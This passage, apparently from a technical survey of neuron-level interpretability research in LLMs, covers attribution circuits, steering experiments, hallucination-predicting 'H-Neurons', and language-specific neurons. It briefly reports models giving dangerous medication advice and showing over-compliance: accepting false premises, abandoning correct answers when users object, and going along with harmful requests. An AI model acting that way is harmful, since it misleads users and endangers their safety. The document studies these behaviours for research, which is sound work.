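logits = model(inputs_embeds=emb.requires_grad_()).logits[0, -1]
r, w = [tok(t, add_special_tokens=False).input_ids[0]
        for t in (" Paris", " Stockholm")]
grads = torch.autograd.grad(logits[r] - logits[w], acts)
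scores = torch.stack([(a * g)[0] for a, g in zip(acts, grads)])
top = scores.flatten().abs().topk(200).indices
```

`scores` has one entry for each layer, token position and neuron. The model should be reloaded before any work that needs ordinary gradients.

### The subject-verb agreement test

Arora and colleagues tested these methods on a standard benchmark in which the model has to match a verb to its subject:

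| Task | Start of the sentence | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each example is paired with one in which the subject's number changes, for instance from "parents" to "parent". For each task, 300 pairs were used to choose the circuit and 40 others to test it.

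With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than MLP-output circuits but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is comparable to the results for SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection for Llama-3.1-8B. Neuron circuits were also much smaller than MLP-output circuits when the researchers chose them without counterpart sentences, setting a′ to zero. Tests with integrated gradients on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

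These findings differ from earlier ones. Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on this kind of task, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Arora and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the earlier work treating MLP-output coordinates as neurons.

The comparison with SAEs is also uneven in the SAEs' favour, because an SAE's error term can join the circuit as a single unit even though it is a whole vector. In the Pythia experiments, removing the error terms of the residual-stream SAEs severely damaged the circuits' performance.

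Agreement is a simple task with only two possible answers, so neurons may do less well on other tasks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neuron circuits with circuits made from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP block using sparse features. On 30 short passages of ordinary text, with 10 to 100 units per token, features from one set of transcoders for Google's Gemma models accounted for more of the computation than the same number of neurons, but those from another type of transcoder did not.

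### Connections between neurons

A list of neurons doesn't show how information passes from one to another. To estimate the connection from a source neuron s to a later target neuron t, Arora and colleagues calculate

connection = a_s × ∂a_t/∂a_s

flow = (connection / a_t) × score_t

Suppose the source accounts for 2 of the target's 5 units of activation, and the target's score is 1.5. The flow, which is the amount of the output that goes through this connection, is 2/5 × 1.5 = 0.6.

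The measured connection between two neurons depends on whether the gradient passes through the MLP blocks between them. If it does, the connection includes indirect routes through other neurons. Blocking the gradient there leaves only the direct effect. In the agreement test, direct connections gave the best circuits.

Scores for single neurons involve the same choice. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* also stops the gradient at later MLP blocks here, which undervalues neurons that act mainly through later neurons. The usual method counts the same effect for both neurons in a chain, so scores from different layers can add up to more than the whole output.

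To test the connections, Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections. They report a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 connections, which they describe as 10% of the candidates. But they also say there are up to 500,000 candidates, which would make the share at least 20%. The 500,000 figure is consistent with 1,000 neurons, since these form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and information can flow in only one direction within a pair. The 10% figure would fit if they had counted each pair twice. Either way, 100,000 connections are far too many for a person to read.

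### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The next experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer it, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier used learned features to trace this kind of reasoning in a Claude model.

Arora and colleagues kept each neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. This left 257 neurons. They then read Transluce's automatic descriptions, chose 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them by hand into six groups:

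| Group | Neurons | Layers | Example of what a neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0–5 | various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6–21 | not given |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | "is" in text about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | words ending in "un" |

The groups of neurons appear in the expected order, with Dallas in early layers and Austin in the last two. Some neuron descriptions match their group less well. For example, one neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and words ending in "un" have no obvious connection to Austin.

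The researchers then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named another state's capital.

This is good evidence that the groups affect the answer, but not that the model normally uses them exactly as labelled. The researchers chose a separate multiplier for each group. A multiplier of −4, for example, reverses an activation's sign and quadruples its size, which may push it far outside its usual range. Applying the same multipliers to random neurons would show how much of the effect is specific to these groups. The 23 neurons are only 9% of those traced, and people selected them because their descriptions made sense, so the remaining 234 could include steps that nobody recognised.

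### One neuron across 50 questions

The highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron is L23/N8079 (neuron 8079 in layer 23). Its activation is negative on these questions. Arora and colleagues tested it on 50 questions of the same form about different cities, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. They could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions by changing only this neuron, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

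After the change, the model usually output the name of the state instead of its capital. This suggests that it had already identified the state in question and that the neuron helps it get from the state to the capital. If the change had simply damaged the model, the output could have been almost anything.

The neuron probably doesn't carry information about which capital to name, because it affects questions with different answers. It may instead write a nearly constant signal on all 50 questions, as the neurons in Yavuz's first study did. Patching in its activation from a question that asks for the state would be a useful further test.

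### The neurons left out by hand

Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. These neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, which suggested to the researchers that the neurons did not provide useful information about any particular task.

However, some of the 12 always-active neurons had high scores. Seven of them appear in the results of another experiment, in which Llama had to fill in a user's gender after reading a message about their interests. One of these, L9/N4255, had an average score of 9.7% of the output when the answer was non-binary and 13.5% when it was male or female. Another, L7/N6673, scored lower for a non-binary answer in 99.5% of comparisons between the two sets of prompts. Other differences between the prompts, such as their length, could explain this, but the results are a reason not to assume that an always-active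 neuron carries no information.

Removing these neurons makes a circuit easier to read, but the published circuit then leaves out some of what the scoring method found. A study that does this should list the removed neurons and their scores.

### ADAG

Sorting hundreds of neurons by hand is slow, and different people may sort them differently. *ADAG* presents a program that groups and labels them automatically. It first makes two profiles of each neuron. The input profile shows how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile shows how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely next token.

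These profiles can include words far from the neuron's position, which an ordinary list of top examples may not explain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the eight preceding tokens alone explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

To compare two neurons, the program calculates the cosine similarity of their input profiles (p) and of their output profiles (q). It sets negative values to zero and combines the two numbers as 2pq / (p + q). If two neurons have similar inputs (0.9) but different outputs (0.1), their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer therefore tend to end up in different groups.

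Language models then write candidate labels for each group, and the program keeps those that best predict the group's profiles. A person still chooses the number of groups, which was 64 for the questions about capitals. On eight groups made by hand, automatic descriptions of the inputs scored 0.77, about the same as an expert's 0.78. Automatic descriptions of the outputs scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. The language model had 20 attempts at each description.

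#### What happens when a group is removed

To test the groups, the researchers set the activations of one group at a time to zero. The table shows the model's top answer for three questions about capitals:

| Label of the removed group | Correct answer: Austin | Correct answer: Sacramento | Correct answer: Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Texas, 93.4% | California, 87.1% | Georgia, 96.5% |
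| State name bias | Austin, 94.1% | Sacramento, 74.2% | Atlanta, 43.6% |
| Capital city initiation | Austin, 87.9% | Sacramento, 93.8% | Georgia, 80.9% |

Without any change, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the first group makes it name the state instead, as steering L23/N8079 did. Removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowers "Austin" to 52.7% and raises "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%, so the model's identification of the state seems less certain.

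The model appears to get the Atlanta question wrong. "Georgia" remains its top answer after almost every removal, often at around 63%. Removing the "state name bias" group makes "Atlanta" the top answer, which suggests that these neurons help cause the mistake. Most other groups have little effect on their own.

The results were less clear in other cases. In Qwen3-32B, removing one group lowered the probability of "Austin" from almost 100% to 1%, but the most likely next token became a formatting mark, which looks more like damage than a change in reasoning. For the sum 18 + 24, the researchers zeroed and then doubled each group in Llama's circuit, and the top answer was always 42. The model may spread the calculation over several groups that can make up for one another.

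#### When the labels are wrong

*ADAG* also examines a prompt in which a user in a hurry has five pills left and can't remember which one to take. Llama sometimes gives dangerous advice, such as taking all five. Without any change to the model, 28% of replies were harmful. The researchers generated 50 replies with each group zeroed and 50 with it doubled.

| Label | Neurons | Harmful replies when zeroed | Harmful replies when doubled |
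|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first group's behavior matches its label, but zeroing it also made 21% of the replies incoherent, compared with 5% normally. The second group responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint about earlier advice, and doubling it makes harmful replies much more common.

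The last two labels are misleading. Removing the "medication safety deflection" group did not increase harmful advice, although its label suggests it would. Removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled the share of harmful replies, although its label suggests the share would fall.

Descriptions of single neurons can be just as unhelpful. In the agreement circuits, L17/N4140 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which is clearly relevant to choosing a verb, but its automatic description mentions words for qualities or categories. In an addition experiment, Arora and colleagues found that L28/N10436 contributes to the answer almost only when the sum ends in 7. Its description mentions years, such as 2017, in texts about US presidents and history. A researcher who selected neurons by searching their descriptions for "plural" or "addition" could easily miss both.

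## Finding neurons linked to a behaviour across many prompts

Circuit tracing starts from a single answer. But some behaviours recur across many prompts, such as inventing facts or writing in French, and researchers study these by comparing neurons over hundreds or thousands of outputs. Most of these studies follow the same recipe:

1. Label each output according to whether it shows the behaviour.
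2. Measure how much each neuron contributed to each output.
3. Select a small set of neurons whose contributions predict the labels.
4. Test the prediction on new outputs.
5. Change the selected neurons' activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values, and a sparse probe uses only a few of those values. The first four steps can show only that certain neurons' activity correlates with the behaviour. The fifth step tests whether those neurons help produce the behaviour, and its results have often been much weaker.

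### H-Neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe to hallucinations, plausible but false statements from a language model. They asked each model short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA and sampled ten answers per question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without declining to answer. This removed lucky guesses and occasional slips. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that held the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

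To measure a neuron's contribution at a token, they compared the length of the vector it writes with the length of the MLP block's whole output. With a for the activation and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector,

contribution = |a| × ‖w_out‖ / ‖MLP output‖

If the activation is −5.28, w_out has a length of 0.5 and the block's output has a length of 20, the contribution is 5.28 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.132. Dividing by the output's length makes values comparable between tokens and layers. It also makes the measure easier to use with OLMo 2, where normalisation rescales the neuron's vector and the block's output by the same factor before the learned gains apply. But the measure ignores the activation's sign, so a neuron gets the same value whether it promotes a set of tokens or suppresses them.

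The probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies each neuron's average contribution c by a learned weight θ and turns the sum into a probability:

Pr(hallucination) = σ(θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + …)

Training minimised the prediction error plus a penalty, λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …), known as L1 regularisation. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. The probe had to separate the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, including the answer tokens of correct answers and the remaining tokens of both kinds of response. A neuron that was active on every answer, true or false, would therefore not help. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. (One formula in the paper gives correct answers the label 1, the reverse of what its text describes, so anyone reproducing the method should follow the text.)

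For the test, they sampled one answer per question and kept equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right half the time. They compared the H-Neurons with the same number of random neurons. The results for the two Llama models were:

| Test questions | Llama-3.1-8B, H-Neurons | Llama-3.1-8B, random | Llama-3.3-70B, H-Neurons | Llama-3.3-70B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70.1% | 56.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
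| General web questions | 63.3% | 53.0% | 67.2% | 58.9% |
| Biomedical questions | 66.0% | 52.9% | 74.3% | 66.9% |
| Questions about invented entities | 43.1% | 50.6% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

The probe for Llama-3.1-8B used about nine of the model's 458,752 neurons (0.02 per thousand). It is striking that so few neurons predict anything, but the probe is wrong on 30% of trivia answers, which limits its practical use.

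In the last row, the models had to answer questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B's H-Neurons did worse than guessing, flagging acceptable responses more often than false ones. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that H-Neurons detect fabrications reliably. High scores on these questions also need careful interpretation, because random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B, perhaps because the right response is to decline and a refusal is easy to tell apart from a confident answer.

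#### Scaling the neurons

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They expected this to affect over-compliance, their term for satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety. Their four tests measured how often a model accepted a false premise, relied on a misleading passage, gave up a correct answer when the user objected, or went along with a harmful request.

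Amplifying the neurons generally made the six models more compliant, and suppressing them made the models less so. This trend did not hold at every setting, and smaller models tended to change more. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. They also found that the probes worked on the base models.

The paper doesn't report the same scaling for random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model. The test with misleading passages is also ambiguous, because a model that had become worse at reading the passage would look less compliant too. None of the four tests measures whether suppressing the neurons leads to fewer false answers to ordinary questions, which is the evidence that would best support the name "H-Neurons".

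### Transfer to other subjects

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi trained a separate probe on each of six subjects and tested each probe on all six. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

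Probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Llama had the smallest drop, 0.160, from about 0.76 to 0.60. Probes transferred better between legal and science questions, with averages of 0.70 and 0.72. A probe trained on computer code in one model scored only 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually ranked right answers above wrong ones.

Vaddi and Vaddi concluded that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. Another explanation is that the tasks differ in more than subject. The general questions came from TriviaQA, but the code task was to decide whether a program has a security flaw, and the financial task was to classify the sentiment of a sentence. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is not an invented fact, and a probe could do well by detecting which option the model chose. If most errors were "yes" on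 one task and "no" on another, such a probe trained on one task would do worse than guessing on the other. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 questions.

In three of the models, they also tested an intervention that doesn't depend on transfer. They multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured the share of wrong answers on the same subject. Setting the activations to zero changed that share by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

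### Neurons with stand-ins

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the H-Neurons procedure on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, with stricter labels. They confirmed that a handful of neurons can predict false answers. They then checked whether the procedure would find the same neurons again, and for Gemma 3 4B it mostly did not:

| Check | Result |
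|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate strongly with an unselected one | 19 of 22 |
| Overlap between selections from resampled data | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top with a different penalty | 0% to 25% |
| Neurons selected on both TriviaQA and biomedical questions | 4 |
| Neurons selected on all three question sets | 0 |

The overlap in the second row is the number of neurons that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. It would be 1 if resampling the data did not change the selection.

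The L1 penalty helps to explain these results. Suppose two neurons always make identical contributions. A weight of 2 on one of them gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on each, and the penalty is 2λ either way. In real data the two neurons differ slightly, and chance variation in the sample decides which one the probe keeps. An L2 penalty, which squares the weights, is 4λ for the single weight and 2λ for the pair, so it spreads the weight over both neurons. A sparse selection can therefore be one of many that would have worked about as well.

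The transfer results fit this account. A probe trained on general web questions reached an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, although the two question sets had no selected neurons in common. The TriviaQA probe reached 0.868 on the biomedical questions. Both scores are higher than most of Vaddi and Vaddi's transfer results, probably because all three sets ask for short factual answers.

Cavus and colleagues also report that zeroing the neurons had a statistically significant effect, which they take as support for the original causal claim. On TriviaQA, however, zeroing them lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, only one point below the 48.2% obtained by zeroing random neurons from the same layers. If the neurons caused false answers, removing them should have raised accuracy. One possible reason for the drop is that the model refused more often, since the automatic judge counted refusals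 as wrong. The published accuracies don't distinguish refusals from false answers.

### A few hundred random neurons

The comparison with random neurons in the original study used equally small groups, about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. In July 2026, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, varied the size of the groups. They tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 21,000 medical questions each, using neurons from one layer at a time. In Llama's best layer, the results were:

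| Neurons used by the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best selected group | 0.863 |
| 500 random neurons | 0.859 |
| All 14,336 neurons in the layer | 0.815 |

Choosing the neurons that were individually most associated with errors helped mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50 neurons. At about 300, randomly chosen neurons did as well. Using the whole layer was worse than using 500 neurons, probably because the probe had more irrelevant values to fit.

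The selected neurons also depended on the ranking measure. For Llama, the top 50 neurons by Swish(x_gate) and the top 50 by the full contribution measure had only four in common. Yet the two measures predicted errors about equally well.

Random neurons may do well partly because the questions come from four datasets that differ greatly in difficulty. Llama's error rate ranges from 1.8% on one to 29.4% on another. Going by the published counts, a probe that only identified which dataset a question came from would get an AUROC of about 0.67. For Meditron-7B, one of the medical models, it would get about 0.77, close to the actual 0.796. Almost any few hundred neurons would probably be enough to distinguish the datasets. Llama's probes do detect more than the dataset, since they reached 0.79 to 0.97 when trained and tested within a single one.

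Steering the selected neurons shifted the model's output only slightly, by 0.012 on the study's scale compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the difference could be due to chance. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, the effect never differed significantly from that of the controls. Some of the tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers and could have missed an effect, but the larger tests showed no effect either. Vankadaru and colleagues steered only one layer, so their result doesn't rule out an effect from steering several layers at once.

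### Why prediction does not show location

A few hundred random neurons can predict a behaviour well even if each one carries almost no information. Suppose every neuron's average contribution is higher on false answers by a tenth of its standard deviation, and the neurons vary independently of one another. Adding up their contributions gives:

| Neurons added together | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
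| 9 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.94 |

No neuron in this example has a special role, and switching off nine of them would leave the others unchanged. Real neurons carry overlapping information, so the gain levels off sooner, as it did in the medical study.

A neuron can also predict an error without helping to cause it. Models tend to store fewer facts about obscure people than about famous ones. A neuron that responds to unusual surnames would therefore be more active before false answers, and a probe could give it a large weight, but zeroing it would not add the missing facts. Other neurons may respond to a consequence of the model's uncertainty, such as several possible answers having similar scores. In the medical study, the probability of the generated token alone gave an AUROC of 0.764 for Llama.

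Neurons that predict a behaviour well can still be useful in a detector, even if the behaviour arises elsewhere. The claim that particular neurons produce the behaviour depends mainly on whether changing them affects it more than changing equally active random neurons does, and on whether other selections of neurons would do just as well. The H-Neurons follow-ups found small effects or none on factual errors. The original result on over-compliance, a different behaviour, could still be right, but it needs a comparison with random neurons.

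### Language-specific neurons

The language of a text is much easier to label than the truth of an answer. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most common way of finding neurons linked to a language, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran models on Wikipedia text in several languages and counted how often each neuron's Swish(x_gate) was positive. Dividing a neuron's rate for each language by the sum of its rates gives shares q that add up to 1, and the neuron's score is

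entropy = −Σ q × ln(q)

The entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the firing. Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | French | Spanish | English | Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.82 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.39 |
| C | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.82 |

For neuron A, the rates add up to 80%, so the shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. Neuron C has the same shares but hardly ever fires. The method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and excludes ones like C by also requiring a high firing rate in at least one language. The cut-off for that rate was 51.5% for Llama-2-70B. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the method to programming languages, with a cut-off of 55.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. It warns that the results depend heavily on such thresholds.

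Tang and colleagues tested the neurons in Llama-2-70B by setting them to zero and having GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the average rating for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. With the Chinese neurons zeroed, the model mixed traditional characters and English phrases into answers that should have been in simplified Chinese. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the rating for French from 4.19 to 2.50, but it also lowered the rating for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, so "French neurons" is too narrow a name. These effects are far larger than any in the hallucination follow-ups.

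#### Llama-3.1

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, used the same method on Llama-3.1-8B with 21 languages. The language neurons were concentrated in layers 17 to 28, whereas in Llama-2 they were mostly in the first and last layers. Related languages shared many of these neurons. Swedish and Danish had 290 in common, around two thirds or more of each language's set. Tibetan had 1,492 neurons, Chinese 681, French 269 and English only 61.

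They then tried to make the model answer simple questions in a different language from the one the user wrote in. They switched off the neurons for the question's language and added the target language's average activations to the target's neurons. The model then answered the German question "Wie geht es dir heute?" in Japanese. Across all language pairs, this method worked 55.4% of the time when they used the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Replacing the activations with the averages worked 42.8% of the time, and adding the difference between the target language's averages and those of the other 20 languages worked 51.2%.

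The method was less reliable for languages that probably had little training text. A program judged only which language the model wrote in, so the success rate doesn't measure whether the answers made sense.

#### What the entropy criterion misses

Tang and colleagues also found few English neurons in Llama-2 and suggested that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data. The scoring method may be the cause instead. A neuron's gate could be positive on every token, with a value around 5 on English text and 1 on everything else. That value distinguishes English from other languages, but the neuron's firing rate is 100% in every language, so it gets the highest possible entropy.

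*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions of each neuron's values instead. For each pair of languages, it measures how much the two distributions overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). It selects the neurons that most clearly separate one or more languages from the rest, including neurons whose values differ between languages only in the negative range.

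In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of the English neurons selected by this method with their averages on other languages raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. Doing the same to the English neurons selected by the entropy method had no measurable effect. Averaged over seven languages, replacing neurons selected by this method did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the intended language as replacing those selected by the entropy method. Replacing the neurons linked only to Chinese had almost no effect, because 93% of the neurons linked to Chinese were also linked to other languages. Replacing 232 neurons that Chinese and Japanese share raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

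The entropy method has another problem when researchers apply it to a gated neuron's full activation, Swish(x_gate) × x_in. The sign of that activation is arbitrary, so whether a neuron counts as firing on French is arbitrary too. The overlap method avoids this problem because flipping the sign doesn't change the overlap between two distributions. In the 2026 experiments, the overlap method still worked well on the full activation, while the entropy-based methods lost much of their effectiveness.

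#### Improving weaker languages

If these neurons help a model to write in a language, strengthening them might improve its performance in languages it handles poorly. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this on Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. They trained the models on English examples of a task, then tested them in other languages while setting the target language's neurons to fixed values. One task was XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The results for Llama 3.1 with neurons from the entropy method were:

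| Language | No change | Neurons set to their average | Neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 80.5% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Hindi | 75.0% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| Urdu | 70.0% | 70.4% | 68.5% |

No gain was larger than half a point. On XQuAD, which asks the model to find an answer in a passage, setting the neurons to their average values reduced the share of exactly correct Chinese answers from 56% to 10%. Choosing the neurons in a different way raised the share to 61%, but that method didn't help consistently in other languages. Training the language neurons didn't help either, and training random neurons gave similar results.

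Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons are polysemantic and that setting them to a fixed value overwrites information the task needs. The third column also shows that a neuron can matter for one ability and not another. Zeroing the neurons made the model clearly worse at predicting text in the language but hardly affected its accuracy on XNLI.

Gurgurov and colleagues dispute the negative result. They added to the activations instead of replacing them, used more languages and didn't train the models on the tasks first. They report mostly neutral effects or improvements of up to 10–20%, and say that activating the target language's own neurons usually helped. Some of the gain, especially in translation, could come from the model writing in the right language more often rather than understanding the text better. Gurgurov and colleagues also found that Hindi and Urdu improved when they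 activated the neurons of almost any language, so that improvement may have little to do with language-specific neurons. Adding similar amounts to random neurons would test this.

### Relation and culture neurons

Researchers have applied similar methods to kinds of knowledge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons linked to a relation, such as "is the CEO of", whatever company the question mentions. For each of 12 relations, they selected the 3,000 units in Llama-2 that best separated questions about it from other questions. (Their units include coordinates of the MLP block's output as well as neurons.)

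Zeroing these units lowered accuracy for most relations, even on questions about people and companies that were not used to select the units. Zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference. The selected units were mostly in the middle layers, and the sets for "mother" and "father" shared 2,053 units. Accuracy almost never fell to zero, and zeroing one relation's units sometimes improved answers about another. Each set therefore affects accuracy on its relation but does not contain all of the model's knowledge about it.

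Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, took more care to exclude neurons that merely respond to the topic. They scored neurons in six models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by activation × gradient on multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries. They then subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options without the question, which removes neurons that only help with the format. They also excluded neurons that scored highly on a reading task in which the answer was always a country named in the passage, because such neurons may respond to a country's name without contributing knowledge of its culture.

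The remaining culture neurons made up less than 1% of the total and were mostly in the early and middle layers. Suppressing them reduced scores on cultural tests by up to 30%, including tests on topics not used to select the neurons, while scores on general language tasks stayed nearly the same.

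## Checking whether a finding holds in another model

Most findings about single neurons come from one model. Neuron 31.9634 affects the word "again" in OLMo-7B-0424, and a researcher who works with OLMo 2 or Llama may hope to find something similar there. "Something similar" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test:

| What carries over | How to test it | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|
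| The neuron with the same layer and number | Compare weights and activations at that index | A model and its fine-tuned versions |
| A matching neuron with another number | Correlate activations over the same text | Separately trained models, for a small share of neurons |
| A type of neuron | Count neurons with the same weight pattern in each layer | Models with a similar design |
| Only the method | Repeat the whole procedure, including its controls | Possibly any model |

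Yavuz's results on two-step questions belong in the last row of the table. The same procedure made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models answer with the intermediate entity, but it selected a new set of neurons for each question in each model.

### Neuron numbers in separate training runs

Before training, software sets a model's weights to random numbers, drawn from the same distribution for every neuron in a layer. The usual training algorithms also treat all the neurons in a layer alike, so shuffling a layer's neurons before training would produce the same trained model with those neurons in the shuffled order. Neuron 500 in one training run is therefore no more likely to resemble neuron 500 in another run than any other neuron in the same layer of that other run.

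Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this fact to test whether two models have a common origin. In each layer, they pair the neurons of the two models so that the total cosine similarity between their w_in vectors is as high as possible. They then check whether paired neurons tend to have similar numbers. The p-value is the probability that two unrelated models would agree at least this well:

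| Models | p-value |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-7B, a version trained further on code | too small for the software to represent |
| Llama-2-7B and Llemma-7B, after 750 billion more tokens | too small for the software to represent |
| Llama-2-7B and the first 7B Llama model | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-70B and Llama-3.1-70B | 0.57 |
| Two runs of the OLMo-7B design, after 18 billion tokens each | 0.82 |

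The two OLMo runs used the same training data and differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data, but that was enough to remove any agreement in neuron numbering. Llemma, however, kept its neuron order through further training on 37.5% as many tokens as were originally used to train Llama 2. A list of neuron numbers from Llama-2-7B is therefore a reasonable starting point in CodeLlama, but useless in Llama 3.1.

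Llama-3.2-3B is an intermediate case because Meta initialised it by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced the number of neurons per layer from 14,336 to 8,192. A neuron in the smaller model may therefore come from one in the larger model but have a different index. Zhu and colleagues match the neurons of two layers twice on the same text, once by x_gate and once by x_in. A neuron's w_gate and w_in stay together when its position changes, so the two matchings agree if the layers have a common origin but not if they are unrelated. They used this test to identify which layers of the 8B model the 3B model's layers came from.

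### From a base model to its fine-tuned versions

Since fine-tuning preserves the order of neurons, a researcher can look up the same index in both models and check whether the neuron still does the same thing. Gao and colleagues did this for H-Neurons, the neurons whose contributions predict false answers. They applied the probes they had trained on six instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models, without changing their neurons or weights. They measured AUROC, which needs no threshold, because fine-tuning often changes the size of activations and a threshold from the tuned model might not suit the base model.

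The probes did better than guessing for all six models on all three question sets, and both Mistral models scored above 0.86 on TriviaQA. Gao and colleagues also compared each neuron's w_in and w_out before and after tuning and ranked the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). In Mistral-Small, the H-Neurons had an average rank of about 0.97, so they were among the neurons that tuning changed least. In the Gemma and Llama models, the averages were above 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random neurons.

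They conclude that these neurons arise in pretraining and that instruction tuning mostly preserves them. The results support this as a claim about prediction, since probes on these neurons predict the base model's errors better than guessing does. But a few hundred random neurons can also predict errors well, so probes on random neurons might transfer to the base model too. The experiment also doesn't test whether the neurons cause false answers in either model.

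Other studies disagree about how much tuning changes neurons, partly because they measure different things. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) projects each neuron's "up" weights, w_in, onto the vocabulary and records the top token. That token was the same in Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version for 75.4% of neurons. For example, neuron 1442 in layer 26 has "dog" as its top token in both. The percentage may understate the similarity, since a tiny change in the weights can swap two nearly tied tokens.

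*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) instead selected the 200 most important neurons for a task in the base model and again in the tuned one. It counted how many had the same layer and number:

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming capitals | 29 of 200 | 58 of 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 39 of 200 | 24 of 200 |

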